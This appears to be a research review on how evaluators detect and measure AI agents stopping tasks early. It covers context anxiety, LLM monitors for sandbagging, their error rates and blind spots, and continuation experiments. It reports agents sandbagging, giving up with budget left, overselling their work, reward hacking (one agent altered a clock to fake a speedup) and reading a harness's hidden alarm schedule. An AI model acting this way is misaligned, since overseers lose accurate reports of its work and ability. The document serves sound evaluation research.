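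Evaluators can also change the effort setting, which controls how much work a Claude model puts into each step. Anthropic lists stopping early on long tasks as a sign that the setting is too low. An agent that says it has run out of options at low effort might have looked for more at high effort. If raising the setting removes most of the early stops, then the setting affects them, whatever reasons the agents gave.

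If a change removes most early stops in reruns, it affects the stopping rate across many runs, but any single run may have stopped for another reason. Some changes also alter more than they seem to. For example, a note about the remaining budget tells the agent how much is left and also reminds it that it is expected to continue.

#### Measurements inside the model

In principle, an evaluator could look for the cause in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each position in the text. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, used hidden states to study whether agents settle into a way of working before a run ends.

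They ran Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to look up facts. They took the hidden state at the end of the fourth step of each run and calculated how similar the runs were to one another:

similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

Here hᵢ is the hidden state in run i, and a cosine of 1 means two hidden states point in the same direction. Ten runs make 45 pairs. Mehta and Datta then measured the variation in run length as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean.

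Questions with more similar hidden states had less variable runs, with a correlation of −0.35. The pattern also appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions. Hidden states from three unfinished runs could predict whether a question's runs would vary a lot, with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's hidden states therefore correlate with how the rest of the run unfolds.

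However, the texts that the runs had found explained much of this. Runs with similar texts behaved similarly, and the similarity of the texts was a better predictor (−0.63) than the hidden states. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for the texts, the hidden states predicted almost nothing. The correlation with hidden states also disappeared on hard questions (−0.02), and evaluators of early stops mostly care about hard tasks.

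The measure could not identify mistakes either, because similarity was about the same for questions the agent consistently got wrong as for those it got right. Mehta and Datta therefore treat the measure as a sign of stability, which doesn't show that an agent settled too soon.

A prompting experiment showed that an internal measurement can be misleading by itself. After the third step, the researchers added either an instruction to commit to a strategy or a neutral text of the same length. The neutral text raised the similarity of the hidden states from 0.922 to 0.979, but the runs became slightly more variable, though this change in variability could have been due to chance. The instruction to commit reduced variability by 28% compared with the neutral text, but didn't improve accuracy. Adding the same text to every run can apparently make hidden states more alike without making the agent's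 behavior more stable.

The study examined how agents settle on an approach. It did not compare hidden states with the reasons agents gave for stopping, and its method would need changes to do so. The main analysis excluded six of the hard questions because too many of their runs had ended before the fourth step, but those could be the runs of interest in a study of early stops.

For now, a good set of reruns provides stronger evidence of why an agent stopped than internal measurements do. Internal measurements also require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of closed models don't normally have.

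### Context anxiety

The best-known case of agents stopping over a supposed shortage of resources is "context anxiety", the tendency of some models to wrap up their work as they approach what they take to be the end of their context window. The name is an analogy, and the reports describe behavior, not a measured emotion.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near its context limit, even with plenty of room left. It also wrote more notes to itself as the context filled up, and sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. A warning at the start of the prompt was not enough to stop this, so Cognition put reminders at both the beginning and the end.

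Cognition then found a workaround that comes close to an experiment. It switched on a version of the model with a context window of 1 million tokens but still limited use to 200,000, and the model behaved normally. The agent could use no more text than before, so a real shortage of space can't explain the difference. The general decline in accuracy over long conversations can't explain it either, because it should have been the same in both cases. The model most likely responded to the apparent size of its window. But Cognition doesn't give the number of runs or the rate of early stops, and the larger version may have differed in other ways.

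According to Anthropic's documentation, the API automatically gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 the size of its context window and, after each tool call, the number of tokens remaining. This could be how the model knew the size. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only other model that receives these messages. If the messages reflected the larger window when Cognition switched it on, they would have shown that the model had far more room.

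This doesn't fit well with what Cognition also observed, that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and that its wrong estimates were very precise. A model that receives an exact count after every tool call should have little need to estimate. Neither company explains the discrepancy. An evaluator who sees such an estimate should compare it with both the messages the model received and the harness's count.

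Anthropic saw the same tendency in its work with Sonnet 4.5. It first tried compaction, in which the scaffold replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that the agent can continue. The problem remained severe enough that Anthropic switched to context resets, which start a new agent with an empty context window and a written handover.

Compaction frees up space, so it should have largely solved the problem if a shortage of remaining tokens had been the only cause. It did not, so the model may also have responded to other signs of a long session, such as the summary itself. This explanation is tentative because compaction changes several things at once.

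#### Later models

According to the engineering post, Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behavior. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the behavior was gone, which made the resets unnecessary. Neither account gives a rate, and both concern Anthropic's own harness.

Anthropic's guidance for 2026 models describes some of this behavior in Claude Fable 5. In very long sessions, the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise its work for a handover, or cuts the work short. Anthropic describes these cases as rare and says a visible countdown of remaining tokens is the most common trigger. It recommends hiding the countdown or telling the model that it has ample context left.

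Anthropic also suggests instructing Fable 5.1 not to treat a long session as a reason to stop. Its *Prompting best practices* lists early stopping with long agent prompts among the differences between Claude Haiku 5.5 and its predecessor, though this may be unrelated to the context window. Evaluators can't assume that the problem disappeared with Sonnet 4.5, but this guidance doesn't show how common it is now.

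Wrapping up near the limit can also be the right decision. If the harness ends the run when the window is full, an agent that keeps going may lose its unfinished work. In an earlier guide, Anthropic recommends telling the model if the scaffold will compact the conversation automatically, because otherwise it may try to finish as the limit approaches. Without this information, a model with an exact token count could still be wrong about what happens when the tokens run out. The evaluator should record any instructions the agent received about what happens at the limit.

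### Imitation, false belief or internal state

When an agent writes that it is tired or running out of room, the statement could be an imitation of how people write, the result of a false belief about resources, or a report of something inside the model. More than one of these can be true of the same run, and there may be other explanations.

#### Imitation

Language models learn from human text, in which people often say that they are tired, short of time or ready to stop for the day, typically after a long effort or a series of failures. A model could reproduce these phrases in similar situations without having any information about its own condition. This would readily explain the long farewells in the UK AI Security Institute's transcripts, since an agent in an automated test has no one to say goodbye to.

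The word-puzzle run in MALT also fits the imitation explanation, since the agent mentioned time constraints and then kept working, as people often do when they use the phrase loosely. But imitation mainly explains the wording, not why one model stops and another continues under the same conditions. It also doesn't easily explain why Cognition's change to the window size would have worked. A defender could reply that people also wrap up when they read that time is short, and that the model has learned this pattern along with the words.

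#### False belief

Here, a model has a false belief if it acts on an incorrect figure or assumption about its resources. The best evidence that such beliefs affect behavior is Cognition's workaround, which changed the agent's behavior by changing the apparent limit while the real one stayed the same. An evaluator can easily test for a false belief by giving the agent the correct figure and seeing whether it continues.

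It works less well for Claude Fable 5, where the usual trigger is a countdown that may be accurate. A model that reads a correct number and still stops early may be misjudging how much context the remaining work will need, or it may have learned to be cautious whenever it sees a countdown. Anthropic suggests reassuring the model that it has "ample context remaining", which adds a judgement that the number is large enough but no new number.

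These possibilities suggest different reruns. If the agent overestimates how many tokens the remaining work needs, showing it how many the first six invoices used should help. Those six used 70,000 tokens, or about 12,000 each, so the other 34 would need roughly 400,000 of the 930,000 left. If the agent has learned a general caution about countdowns, this calculation may have little effect, and removing the countdown should work better.

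#### A report of an internal state

Mehta and Datta's predictions from unfinished runs show that models have internal states that correlate with their later behavior. Models' performance also declines as the context fills. A model could in principle have learned to detect signs of that decline and describe them with the nearest human word, such as "tired". Its statement would then be informative about the decline, even if nothing in the model resembled human tiredness.

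This is possible but has not been shown. Mehta and Datta's measure compares several runs, so an agent in a single run could not observe it in itself. The experiments with hints also give reason to doubt that models reliably report what influences them. A model trained on text about declining accuracy in long conversations could mention the decline without detecting it in itself.

To test this reading, researchers would have to find an internal signal that predicts the agent's talk of fatigue better than conversation length and visible token count do, then change that signal directly while leaving the text the same. If the agent stopped mentioning fatigue when the signal was low and started again when it was high, its statements about fatigue would probably be reports of that signal. To find out whether the signal also made the agent end the task early, they could check whether the stopping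 rate changed too.

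## Using language models to find early stops, and their error rates

Labelling transcripts by hand takes too long when an evaluation has thousands of runs. Evaluators therefore often use a monitor, a language model that reads transcripts and scores them for a given behavior. Monitors miss some early stops and flag some runs that contain none. When early stops are rare, these false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

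### How METR's monitor works

METR tested several monitors on its MALT transcripts. A program cuts each transcript into chunks and repeats the first five messages of the run with every chunk, so that the model always sees the task. The model then returns a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. METR also tried asking for several yes-or-no votes and using the share of yes votes as the score, which worked about as well but was expensive.

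The sandbagging prompt is meant to detect whether the agent is intentionally underperforming. It lists six signs, including deliberate mistakes in basic commands, imitation of a weaker model, and "giving up suspiciously early" with plenty of time or resources left. The prompt also covers reasoning about how hard to try and how to avoid detection, but excludes honest failures and good-faith attempts.

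A monitor that followed this prompt perfectly would still miss many early stops. For example, the agent that submitted 49 answers after misjudging the length of its file seems to have acted in good faith, so its correct sandbagging score would be 0. The prompt also has no field for the harness's budget figures, so the monitor can't tell how much of the budget the agent had left unless the transcript mentions it.

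Splitting a run into chunks makes early stops harder to recognise. An agent's claim that it has finished is usually in the last chunk, but the evidence against the claim may be in an earlier one. Long runs also give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If an evaluator flags a run when any of its chunks gets a high score, and 1% of harmless chunks do, it will flag about 10% of harmless runs with ten chunks, assuming the errors are independent.

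### Results on MALT

METR uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well each monitor separated positive runs from benign ones. AUROC is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen positive run higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best monitor, GPT-5, reached 0.91 for sandbagging and 0.96 for reward hacking (exploiting a task in an unintended way to get a high score).

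An evaluator has to choose a score above which a run is flagged. METR estimated that its staff could review the flags if about 5% of benign runs were flagged. At that false-positive rate, the best monitor caught 78% of the sandbagging runs. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and METR didn't refine its prompt, so a newer model with a refined prompt might do better.

The scores were mostly 0 or 10, so an evaluator has few useful thresholds to choose from. The stated reasons can also be wrong. In one run, an agent altered the clock to make its program appear 1,000 times faster. The monitor, o4-mini, gave a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

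The monitor detected sandbagging less well when METR hid the agent's reasoning from it. METR thinks this is because some sandbagging behaviors, such as considering how well to perform, may never appear in the agent's messages or commands. Hiding the reasoning should matter less for finding early stops, since the log still contains the unfinished work and the submission, but it matters more for explaining why the agent stopped.

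### What the MALT results say about natural early stops

The 78% detection rate is almost no evidence of how often natural early stops are detected. None of MALT's 1,505 prompted runs, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has the "gives up" label, and METR doesn't report a separate detection rate for the 32 natural runs that have it.

If the positive set contained only the prompted runs and the 32 natural cases, the monitor would have caught about 1,199 of 1,537 runs, or 78%. It could have reached that rate by catching all 32 natural cases and 77.5% of the prompted runs, or none of the natural cases and 79.7% of the prompted runs.

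The false-positive rate may not carry over to other agents either. Of the 1,014 human-reviewed benign runs, 988 came from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that writes less about what it is doing, or makes more clumsy mistakes, could trigger more false alarms. The prompted and benign runs also came from different models, so differences in style might have made them easier to tell apart. METR found that telling the monitor which model had produced a run made no difference, but this doesn't rule out an effect of style.

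### When most flags are wrong

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs are early stops, and that a monitor detects them at the rates METR measured for sandbagging. It will flag 78% of the 20 early stops and 5% of the other 980 runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stops | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Other runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **All runs** | **65** | **935** | **1,000** |

Only about a quarter of the flags are correct. An evaluator who used the flag rate as the rate of early stops would report 6.5%, more than three times the true rate of 2%.

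Filtering the runs with simple checks before the monitor reads them can raise the share of flags that are correct. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 runs failed with more than half their budget left, and that these include all 20 early stops. If the monitor reads only those 200, it will flag about 16 early stops and nine other runs, so nearly two-thirds of its flags will be correct. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the other 180 runs look more like early stops than the excluded runs do, and the monitor may wrongly flag more of them.

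An evaluator can also correct the flag rate. It consists of the early stops that the monitor catches and the other runs that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = true-positive rate × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence, the share of runs that are early stops, gives:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

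In the example, the expected flag rate is 6.46% before rounding. The estimate is (0.0646 − 0.05) / (0.78 − 0.05) = 0.0146 / 0.73 = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 2%. The formula estimates how many early stops there are, but it doesn't identify which of the 65 flagged runs are early stops.

#### When the correction breaks down

The estimate is very uncertain when the flag rate is close to the false-positive rate. With 1,000 runs, chance variation in the number of flags alone gives a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 4.1%. If the monitor flagged only 45 runs, the formula would give a negative prevalence.

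The error rates are also estimates. A false-positive rate of 5% measured on about 1,000 benign runs could be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.3%. For the same number of flags, the estimated prevalence is 3.7% if the false-positive rate is 3.7%, but 0.2% if it is 6.3%. The formula is also of little use for a monitor that flags early stops only slightly more often than other runs, because it divides by the difference between those two rates, which is close to zero.

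Both rates also have to apply to the runs being evaluated. If the monitor catches only 40% of natural early stops but the evaluator uses the 78% measured on prompted sandbagging, the estimate falls from 2% to about 1%. Using one false-positive rate for different models can also distort comparisons between them. If two models both stop early in 2% of runs, but the monitor's false-positive rate is 5% for one and 8% for the other, an evaluator who uses 5% for both will estimate that the first stops early in 2% of runs and the second in 6%.

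### Judges that pass agents for acting too soon

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how badly a language model can judge transcripts of customer service agents. The experiment used tau2-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent can change a database, and a policy document specifies which changes are allowed. Two people labelled 120 of the 2,160 conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation that didn't qualify.

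Im calls this a premature commitment. The agent acted when it should have held back, so the error is related to an early stop but is not one. The results are still relevant because both errors can end in a polite message that makes the job sound finished.

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with the policy | 11 | 0 |
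| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The GPT-4.1 models approved nearly everything. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, did better without the policy document. With the document, it caught every forbidden change but rejected 40 of the 55 fully correct conversations. Eleven cases are too few to estimate rates precisely (6 of 11 is compatible with a true rate between 23% and 83%), but the change in strictness is too large to be due to chance.

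The simple rule uses no language model. It checks whether the database changed if the task called for a change, and stayed the same if it didn't, so it needs an answer key and can't tell whether an expected change was correct. In a test of early stops, a harness that counts finished invoice rows would serve the same purpose.

A monitor's consistency is not evidence of its accuracy. When GPT-4.1 mini judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. Running the monitor several times would not have revealed this low agreement.

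In one of the conversations, the agent did give up. An automatic check wrongly rejected a customer's cancellation and return requests three times, and the agent ended the conversation without making the changes. The judge passed it. The check was wrong because it read a shortened version of the conversation that left out the customer's authentication. A monitor that reads shortened transcripts or separate chunks could make the same mistake.

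### Monitors tested on how agents stop

Several studies from 2026 compared language models with people on questions closer to early stopping. The models did well at identifying what an agent did, but much worse at judging whether it had stopped at the right time.

Classifying single actions is comparatively easy for language models. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a model labelled the purpose of each action in Terminal-Bench runs, and its agreement with three annotators ranged from 0.758 to 0.965 (kappa). Recognising that an agent declined to act also seems fairly easy. The judge used in AGENTABSTAIN disagreed with the majority of three people on only four of 200 responses, and in all four it labelled the response an abstention when the majority did not.

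Dubois and colleagues report an even better result, an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 labelled samples, for a monitor that detects refusals in cybersecurity runs. (F1 combines the share of true cases found and the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) But the researchers noticed only while reviewing these results that some agents abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable. They added this behavior to the definition and reran the monitor but give no new score, so the 0.998 doesn't show how accurately the monitor detects giving up.

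Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, come closer to testing early stops directly. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort failed web-browsing runs into four categories, then checked its accuracy on ten hand-labelled runs from each category. The model matched the hand labels in all ten cases of "wrong termination" and in eight of the ten cases where the agent made no reasonable attempt.

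Neither category matches early stops exactly. Wrong termination covers any run that the agent ended with an incorrect answer, even if it worked carefully. The other category includes agents that quit immediately and agents that reached the right page but never ended the run. Ten correct answers out of ten are also compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%.

#### Judging whether the stop came too soon

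In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) asked language models whether an agent had stopped at a good time. The agents explored a code repository and wrote an explanation of it, so they had to decide when they understood enough. Three models rated the stopping points of 407 runs on a four-point scale, and all three gave the same rating in only 20% of runs.

Agreement with a single human annotator was also poor. On 50 runs, the weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close ratings, was 0.237, compared with 0.547 for the question of whether the explanation addressed the task. The annotator worked quickly, so some of the disagreement may be due to their mistakes. But the three models also disagreed with one another, which suggests that the question was hard to answer from a transcript.

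Judges can also be too reluctant to accept that work is finished. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) gave a fresh copy of a coding agent's model the bug report, the current patch and a passing test, and asked it whether to submit. The model chose to continue in 160 of 272 cases in which the patch already passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Its caution was understandable because it couldn't see those tests, but an evaluator using this judge to find early submissions would have wrongly flagged 59% of these correct patches.

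A narrower definition should make early stops easier to identify. The judge in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) looks for "premature completion", in which the agent declares the task complete while an explicit requirement is visibly unmet. A reader can check this against the instructions without deciding how much work would have been enough. As evidence of the judge's accuracy, the paper relies on the Terminal-Bench researchers' comparison of their own judge with human annotators. But the paper added instructions and worked examples to the prompt, so the original accuracy may not carry over.

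Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined real coding sessions and measured overselling, which means giving the user a misleadingly positive picture of the work. It did not measure laziness because neglect was hard to prove from a transcript, even when an agent could easily have checked more or seemed to avoid a task. Overselling includes many early submissions, but also finished work with an exaggerated claim about a side issue.

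None of these results gives the two rates that the prevalence formula requires, measured on natural early stops in an ordinary mix of runs. For now, evaluators have to measure them on their own transcripts.

### Validating a monitor

The evaluator first needs a set of runs that people have labelled without seeing the monitor's output. Meridian Labs recommends a separate set for each scanner. The evaluator can use part of the set to improve the monitor's prompt, but should measure the error rates on the rest. A detection rate of 78% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points if the test set contains 100 early stops, and about 14 points if it contains 32.

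If 2% of runs stop early, someone would have to read about 5,000 random runs to find 100 early stops. The simple checks described earlier can find them faster, but they are more likely to catch obvious cases. If most of the examples come from a search for phrases such as "I am unable to continue", the monitor's measured detection rate will probably be too high.

Artificial early stops can reveal faults in a monitor. An evaluator could take a successful run, remove the last third of the work, add a submission, and check whether the monitor flags the shortened version but not the original. Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026) shows why the original matters. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with inserted faults, depending on the type of fault, even though the faults left the reply unchanged and the judge could not see them. Subtracting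 the flag rate on the original runs reveals that these flags were not real detections. When the same model had to check every step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

The monitor should identify early stops and explain them in response to separate prompts. Otherwise, a plausible innocent explanation may persuade it that no early stop occurred. *Terminal Agents* (2026) uses a similar design, with one prompt per question, a requirement to cite the relevant steps, and a "null" answer for unknown values. For early stops, the two prompts could look like this:

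| | Prompt about the event | Prompt about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | All failed runs | Confirmed early stops |
| Extra information | Budget left, parts finished, known feasibility | Limits shown to the agent, tool errors |
| Question | Did the agent stop before finishing? | What most likely made it stop? |
| Answers | A label from the codebook, or "unclear" | A cause with a confidence level, or "unknown" |

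A second model then checks every flagged run. Transluce had GPT-5.6 Sol make the strongest case against each serious flag before deciding whether to overturn it, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements. A second model can remove careless errors, but it may share the first model's systematic errors. In Zhuo and Liu's study, the models' ratings of stopping points agreed more with one another than with the human's. A person should therefore review at least a sample of the flags that the second model confirms or overturns.

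The evaluator also has to read a random sample of the unflagged runs, as after a search with simple checks. In the example with 65 flags, finding one early stop among 200 of the 935 unflagged runs would suggest about five missed cases, which, added to the 16 confirmed ones, makes 21. Unlike the prevalence formula, this estimate doesn't depend on error rates from another dataset, but one case in 200 is compatible with up to 26 missed early stops. Dubois and colleagues advise validating the whole setup again when the monitor model changes. Doing so also makes sense when the agent under test changes, since a new agent may stop in ways that the labelled set doesn't contain.

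## Making agents continue to see what they could have done

A transcript can show that an agent stopped early, but not whether it would have succeeded if it had continued. In a continuation test, the evaluator checks this by making a stopped agent continue or by removing its option to stop. If the invoice agent fills in the other 34 rows when the harness prompts it to continue, its first score clearly underestimated its ability. If it makes no progress, the evaluator learns less, because a different message or a larger budget might have worked.

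The test is only worth running on agents that stop with budget left. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks, Gemini had used a median of 19% of its budget when it ended unsuccessful runs, and Jev 15%. Qwen, DeepSeek and Sol had used about 94% to 96%, so telling them to continue could have changed little.

### Five forms of the test

Each form changes something besides the agent's persistence:

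| Form | What the harness does | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Continue message | Answers a stop with an instruction to keep working | The agent may conclude that its work is wrong |
| No submit tool | Keeps the agent running until it reaches a limit | The agent cannot mark any version as final |
| Required check | Accepts a submission only if it passes a test | The agent learns what the test found |
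| Budget display | Shows the time, tokens or steps left | The agent can plan around the limit |
| Restart from a saved state | Restores the files and conversation from the moment of stopping | The model generates a new reply, and background programs may be gone |

Some continue messages also redefine the task. The scaffold in the UK AI Security Institute's study sent a plain "continue", but the message in *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), a study of research agents, adds that "there is no fixed 'done'". This addition removes any good reason the agent had to consider its work complete.

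Coding agents now offer required checks as a product feature. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a "stop hook" is a small program that runs when the model is about to end its turn and can block it from doing so. According to *Use the Stop hook to drive Claude toward a terminal condition*, the most common hook runs the project's tests and, if they fail, sends their output back to the model. If the agent then succeeds, the test output may have helped it more than the extra persistence. Early Terms' *Stop hook* explains that an agent that can never pass the tests could loop forever, so the hook receives a flag to guard against this. According to VentureBeat, Claude Code's /goals command similarly separates doing the task from judging whether it is finished.

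A budget display can make agents use up their budget without achieving more. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents a source of information that kept failing. Agents that knew their budget answered only on their last action, whether they had eight or 16. With 16, they made about twice as many tool calls but were no more successful. Models prone to context anxiety may instead stop sooner when they see a countdown.

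A restart can keep or discard the conversation. *Returning to Development States* (2026) restores a coding agent's files but starts a new conversation. The new agent doesn't see the earlier failed attempts, so it may succeed because it takes a fresh approach.

### The PaperBench experiment

The best-known continuation test is *PaperBench* (April 2025), in which Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. An agent received the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and had to write all the code without looking at theirs. It had up to 12 hours and one graphics processor. It also had to supply a script that reproduced the results, and the researchers ran that script on a fresh machine.

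The researchers graded each attempt with a rubric that they had written with one of the paper's authors. A rubric is a tree that divides the replication into smaller and smaller requirements, 8,316 of them at the lowest level across the 20 papers. Each of these is pass or fail, and asks whether the agent wrote a piece of code correctly, whether the code ran, or whether a result matched the paper. The score of every larger requirement is the weighted average of its parts:

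score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here, s is the score of a part and w is its weight. If a requirement has two parts with weights of 3 and 1, and the agent satisfies only the first, the requirement scores 75%. The score at the top of the tree is the replication score. A language model did the grading, with an F1 score of 0.83 against human graders.

Six models attempted each paper three times in BasicAgent, a scaffold that let them end the run themselves. Starace and colleagues read several of the logs and found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early. The agents claimed they had replicated the whole paper or had met a problem they couldn't solve. Many also said their instructions asked for only a partial replication. The task instructions did tell them not to worry about failing to reproduce particular parts, but the system prompt told them not to stop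 until they had replicated everything.

The researchers then built IterativeAgent, which had no tool for ending the run. They prompted the model to take only the next step towards replicating the paper. When the model replied without calling a tool, the scaffold told it that it had plenty of time and should prioritise the most important parts.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Change in points |
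|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 |

All three models are long out of date, but the experiment still shows how much a continuation test can change a result. Claude led o1 by 7.8 points in the first scaffold and trailed it by 8.3 in the second. The average for o1 rose on all 20 papers, while Claude's fell on 14. Claude's published scores for the individual papers average 19.8% with BasicAgent, not 21.0%, so the true fall may be less than four points.

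The gain for o1 came entirely from writing more code. Its score on code-writing requirements rose from 19.5% to 43.3%, but its score for running the code fell from 5.7% to 4.5%, and it matched none of the papers' results in either scaffold. A 36-hour run scored 26.0%, only 1.6 points more than the 12-hour runs, and made most of its progress in the first hour.

### Separating the prompt from the option to stop

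IterativeAgent changed both the prompts and the option to stop, so the experiment filled only two of the four cells needed to separate their effects:

| | Original prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent can end the run** | o1 13.2%, Claude 21.0% | Not tested |
| **Agent cannot end the run** | Not tested | o1 24.4%, Claude 16.1% |

o1 may have improved because it could no longer stop, because it worked in smaller steps, or both. The prompt also affected stopping directly, since Starace and colleagues found that asking for only the next step made early finishes much less likely. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, a version of the benchmark for Inspect, describes the iterative agent as mostly the basic one without a submit tool and with a different continuation prompt. The published system prompts differ in other ways too. BasicAgent's tells the model to check its reproduction script,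 while IterativeAgent's omits this and recommends overwriting existing files where that makes sense.

The new prompt is the more likely cause of the drop in Claude's score. Claude had rarely finished early, so losing the option to stop should have affected it less than the other models. The researchers suspect that Claude would have beaten o1's 24.4% with its original prompt and no way to end the run, but they didn't test this. The drop is therefore good evidence that a scaffold designed to bring out more of one model's ability can hide some of another's, but only weak evidence that forcing an agent to continue makes its work worse.

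### A cleaner experiment

A better experiment would compare what happens after the same stop with and without continuation:

1. Save the files and the conversation whenever an agent tries to end its run.
2. Use hidden tests to sort these saved states into finished and unfinished work.
3. Within each group, randomly assign every state to "stop stands" or "continue".
4. In the "continue" runs, send the same short, neutral message and allow the same extra budget.
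5. Score the final files of all the runs without telling the graders which runs continued.

Among the unfinished states, the difference between the two conditions shows how much agents gain by continuing. The finished states are the control group and show how often agents damage correct work when the harness makes them continue. Both groups need the same message because an agent in real use doesn't know whether its work will pass the hidden tests.

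Suppose 240 runs stop, 120 with the task unfinished and 120 with it finished, and half of each group continues. If 15 of the 60 unfinished runs that continue succeed, the gain is 25% (95% confidence interval about 16% to 37%). If three of the 60 finished runs that continue end up broken, the damage is 5% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 14%). Even 240 stops therefore give only a rough estimate of the damage.

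If a program can score the saved files, the evaluator can score them as each agent left them, continue the run from a copy, and compare the scores before and after. Random assignment is then needed only if there isn't enough money to continue every run. Spending the same extra budget on new attempts from the beginning would also be useful, since agents may gain as much from a second try as from continuing the first.

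#### Practical problems

The files and the conversation have to come from the same moment, or the conversation may include edits that are no longer in the files. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, saves both after every turn and bans background processes, so a restart loses nothing. *SecondChance* (2026) compares tool outputs, database values and file fingerprints with the originals before it lets the model act.

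A model can also give different replies from the same state. *RippleCP* (2026), which compares branches of coding runs, could not control the models' randomness and found that the difference between two matched branches could change sign. Evaluators should therefore continue each state several times, and treat continuations of the same task as related when they calculate confidence intervals.

The agent must not be able to find out which condition it is in. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) restores failed coding submissions and tells the agent that external verification failed, for up to eight rounds. It also sends false alarms after some correct submissions, to see whether the agent breaks the working code. In the first version, the harness stored its schedule of alarms in files the agent could read. GPT-5.6 opened at least one of these files in 13% to 19% of attempts, and the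 researchers had to repeat the experiment.

### Results on newer models

In a study published in November 2026, Kang and colleagues ran the closest recent equivalent of the PaperBench test. Their agents tried to exploit known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each run could earn up to 16 points for verified capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker wants. In one condition, the run ended the first time the agent stopped. In the other, the harness sent a fixed message each time the agent stopped, and the model summarised the conversation whenever it grew too long. Both conditions allowed 2,000 turns.

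Making agents continue raised the average score from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The two conditions used separate runs, but agents also gained capabilities within a single run after they first stopped, so chance differences between runs can't explain the whole gain.

The agents were sometimes wrong about what they couldn't do. In the cases that Kang and colleagues could compare, DeepSeek later achieved 10.6% of the capabilities it had declared impossible, and MiMo 13.7%. But most of the benefit of continuing came early. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 points in turns 101 to 200 and only 0.04 in turns 501 to 600, when 42% of its turns were further attempts to stop. In one run, it ended up repeating the same sentence.

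Kang and colleagues then changed the harness to summarise the conversation as soon as four of the last 20 replies were stops, and to tell the model to record "impossible" capabilities as unproven. On the 21 tasks in which a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached the highest capability, DeepSeek's average rose from 5.95 to 6.65. Runs cost an average of $2.82, compared with $3.36 for ordinary continuation and $0.21 when the first stop ended the run. An evaluation that uses a plain continue message can therefore still underestimate an agent, although the new summaries changed more than the agent's persistence.

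This experiment could not measure damage to finished work, because a capability counted permanently once the agent demonstrated it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), the benchmark that Kang and colleagues used, reports runs with mid-run coaching separately from its main results. In those runs, coaching could help or hurt, depending on the model.

#### Continuing without succeeding

In some studies, agents worked for longer but achieved little more. In 2026, Liu tested a required check that accepted an answer only if the log contained evidence for every claim in it. The design was similar to the one above, with each task started from both a finished and an unfinished state. The check reduced premature stops from 40 of 66 unfinished runs to none. However, the number of properly supported answers across both kinds of state rose only from 92 to 97 of 132, a difference that could be due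 to chance. The agents had just four decisions and three extra tool calls, so a larger budget might have helped. When a language model did the checking instead, it needlessly continued 21 of 66 finished runs.

*Back to Basics* (2026) removed early stops through training. A web agent that had practised on short exercises ended full tasks after a median of eight steps on WebArena-Lite, a set of website tasks. Another version, trained without the final "done" step of each exercise, used all 40 of its allowed actions in 96% of runs. Its success rate was 22.5%, compared with 20.3% for the agent that stopped early. On a second set of tasks, its success rate was 34.4%, compared with 39.2%. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

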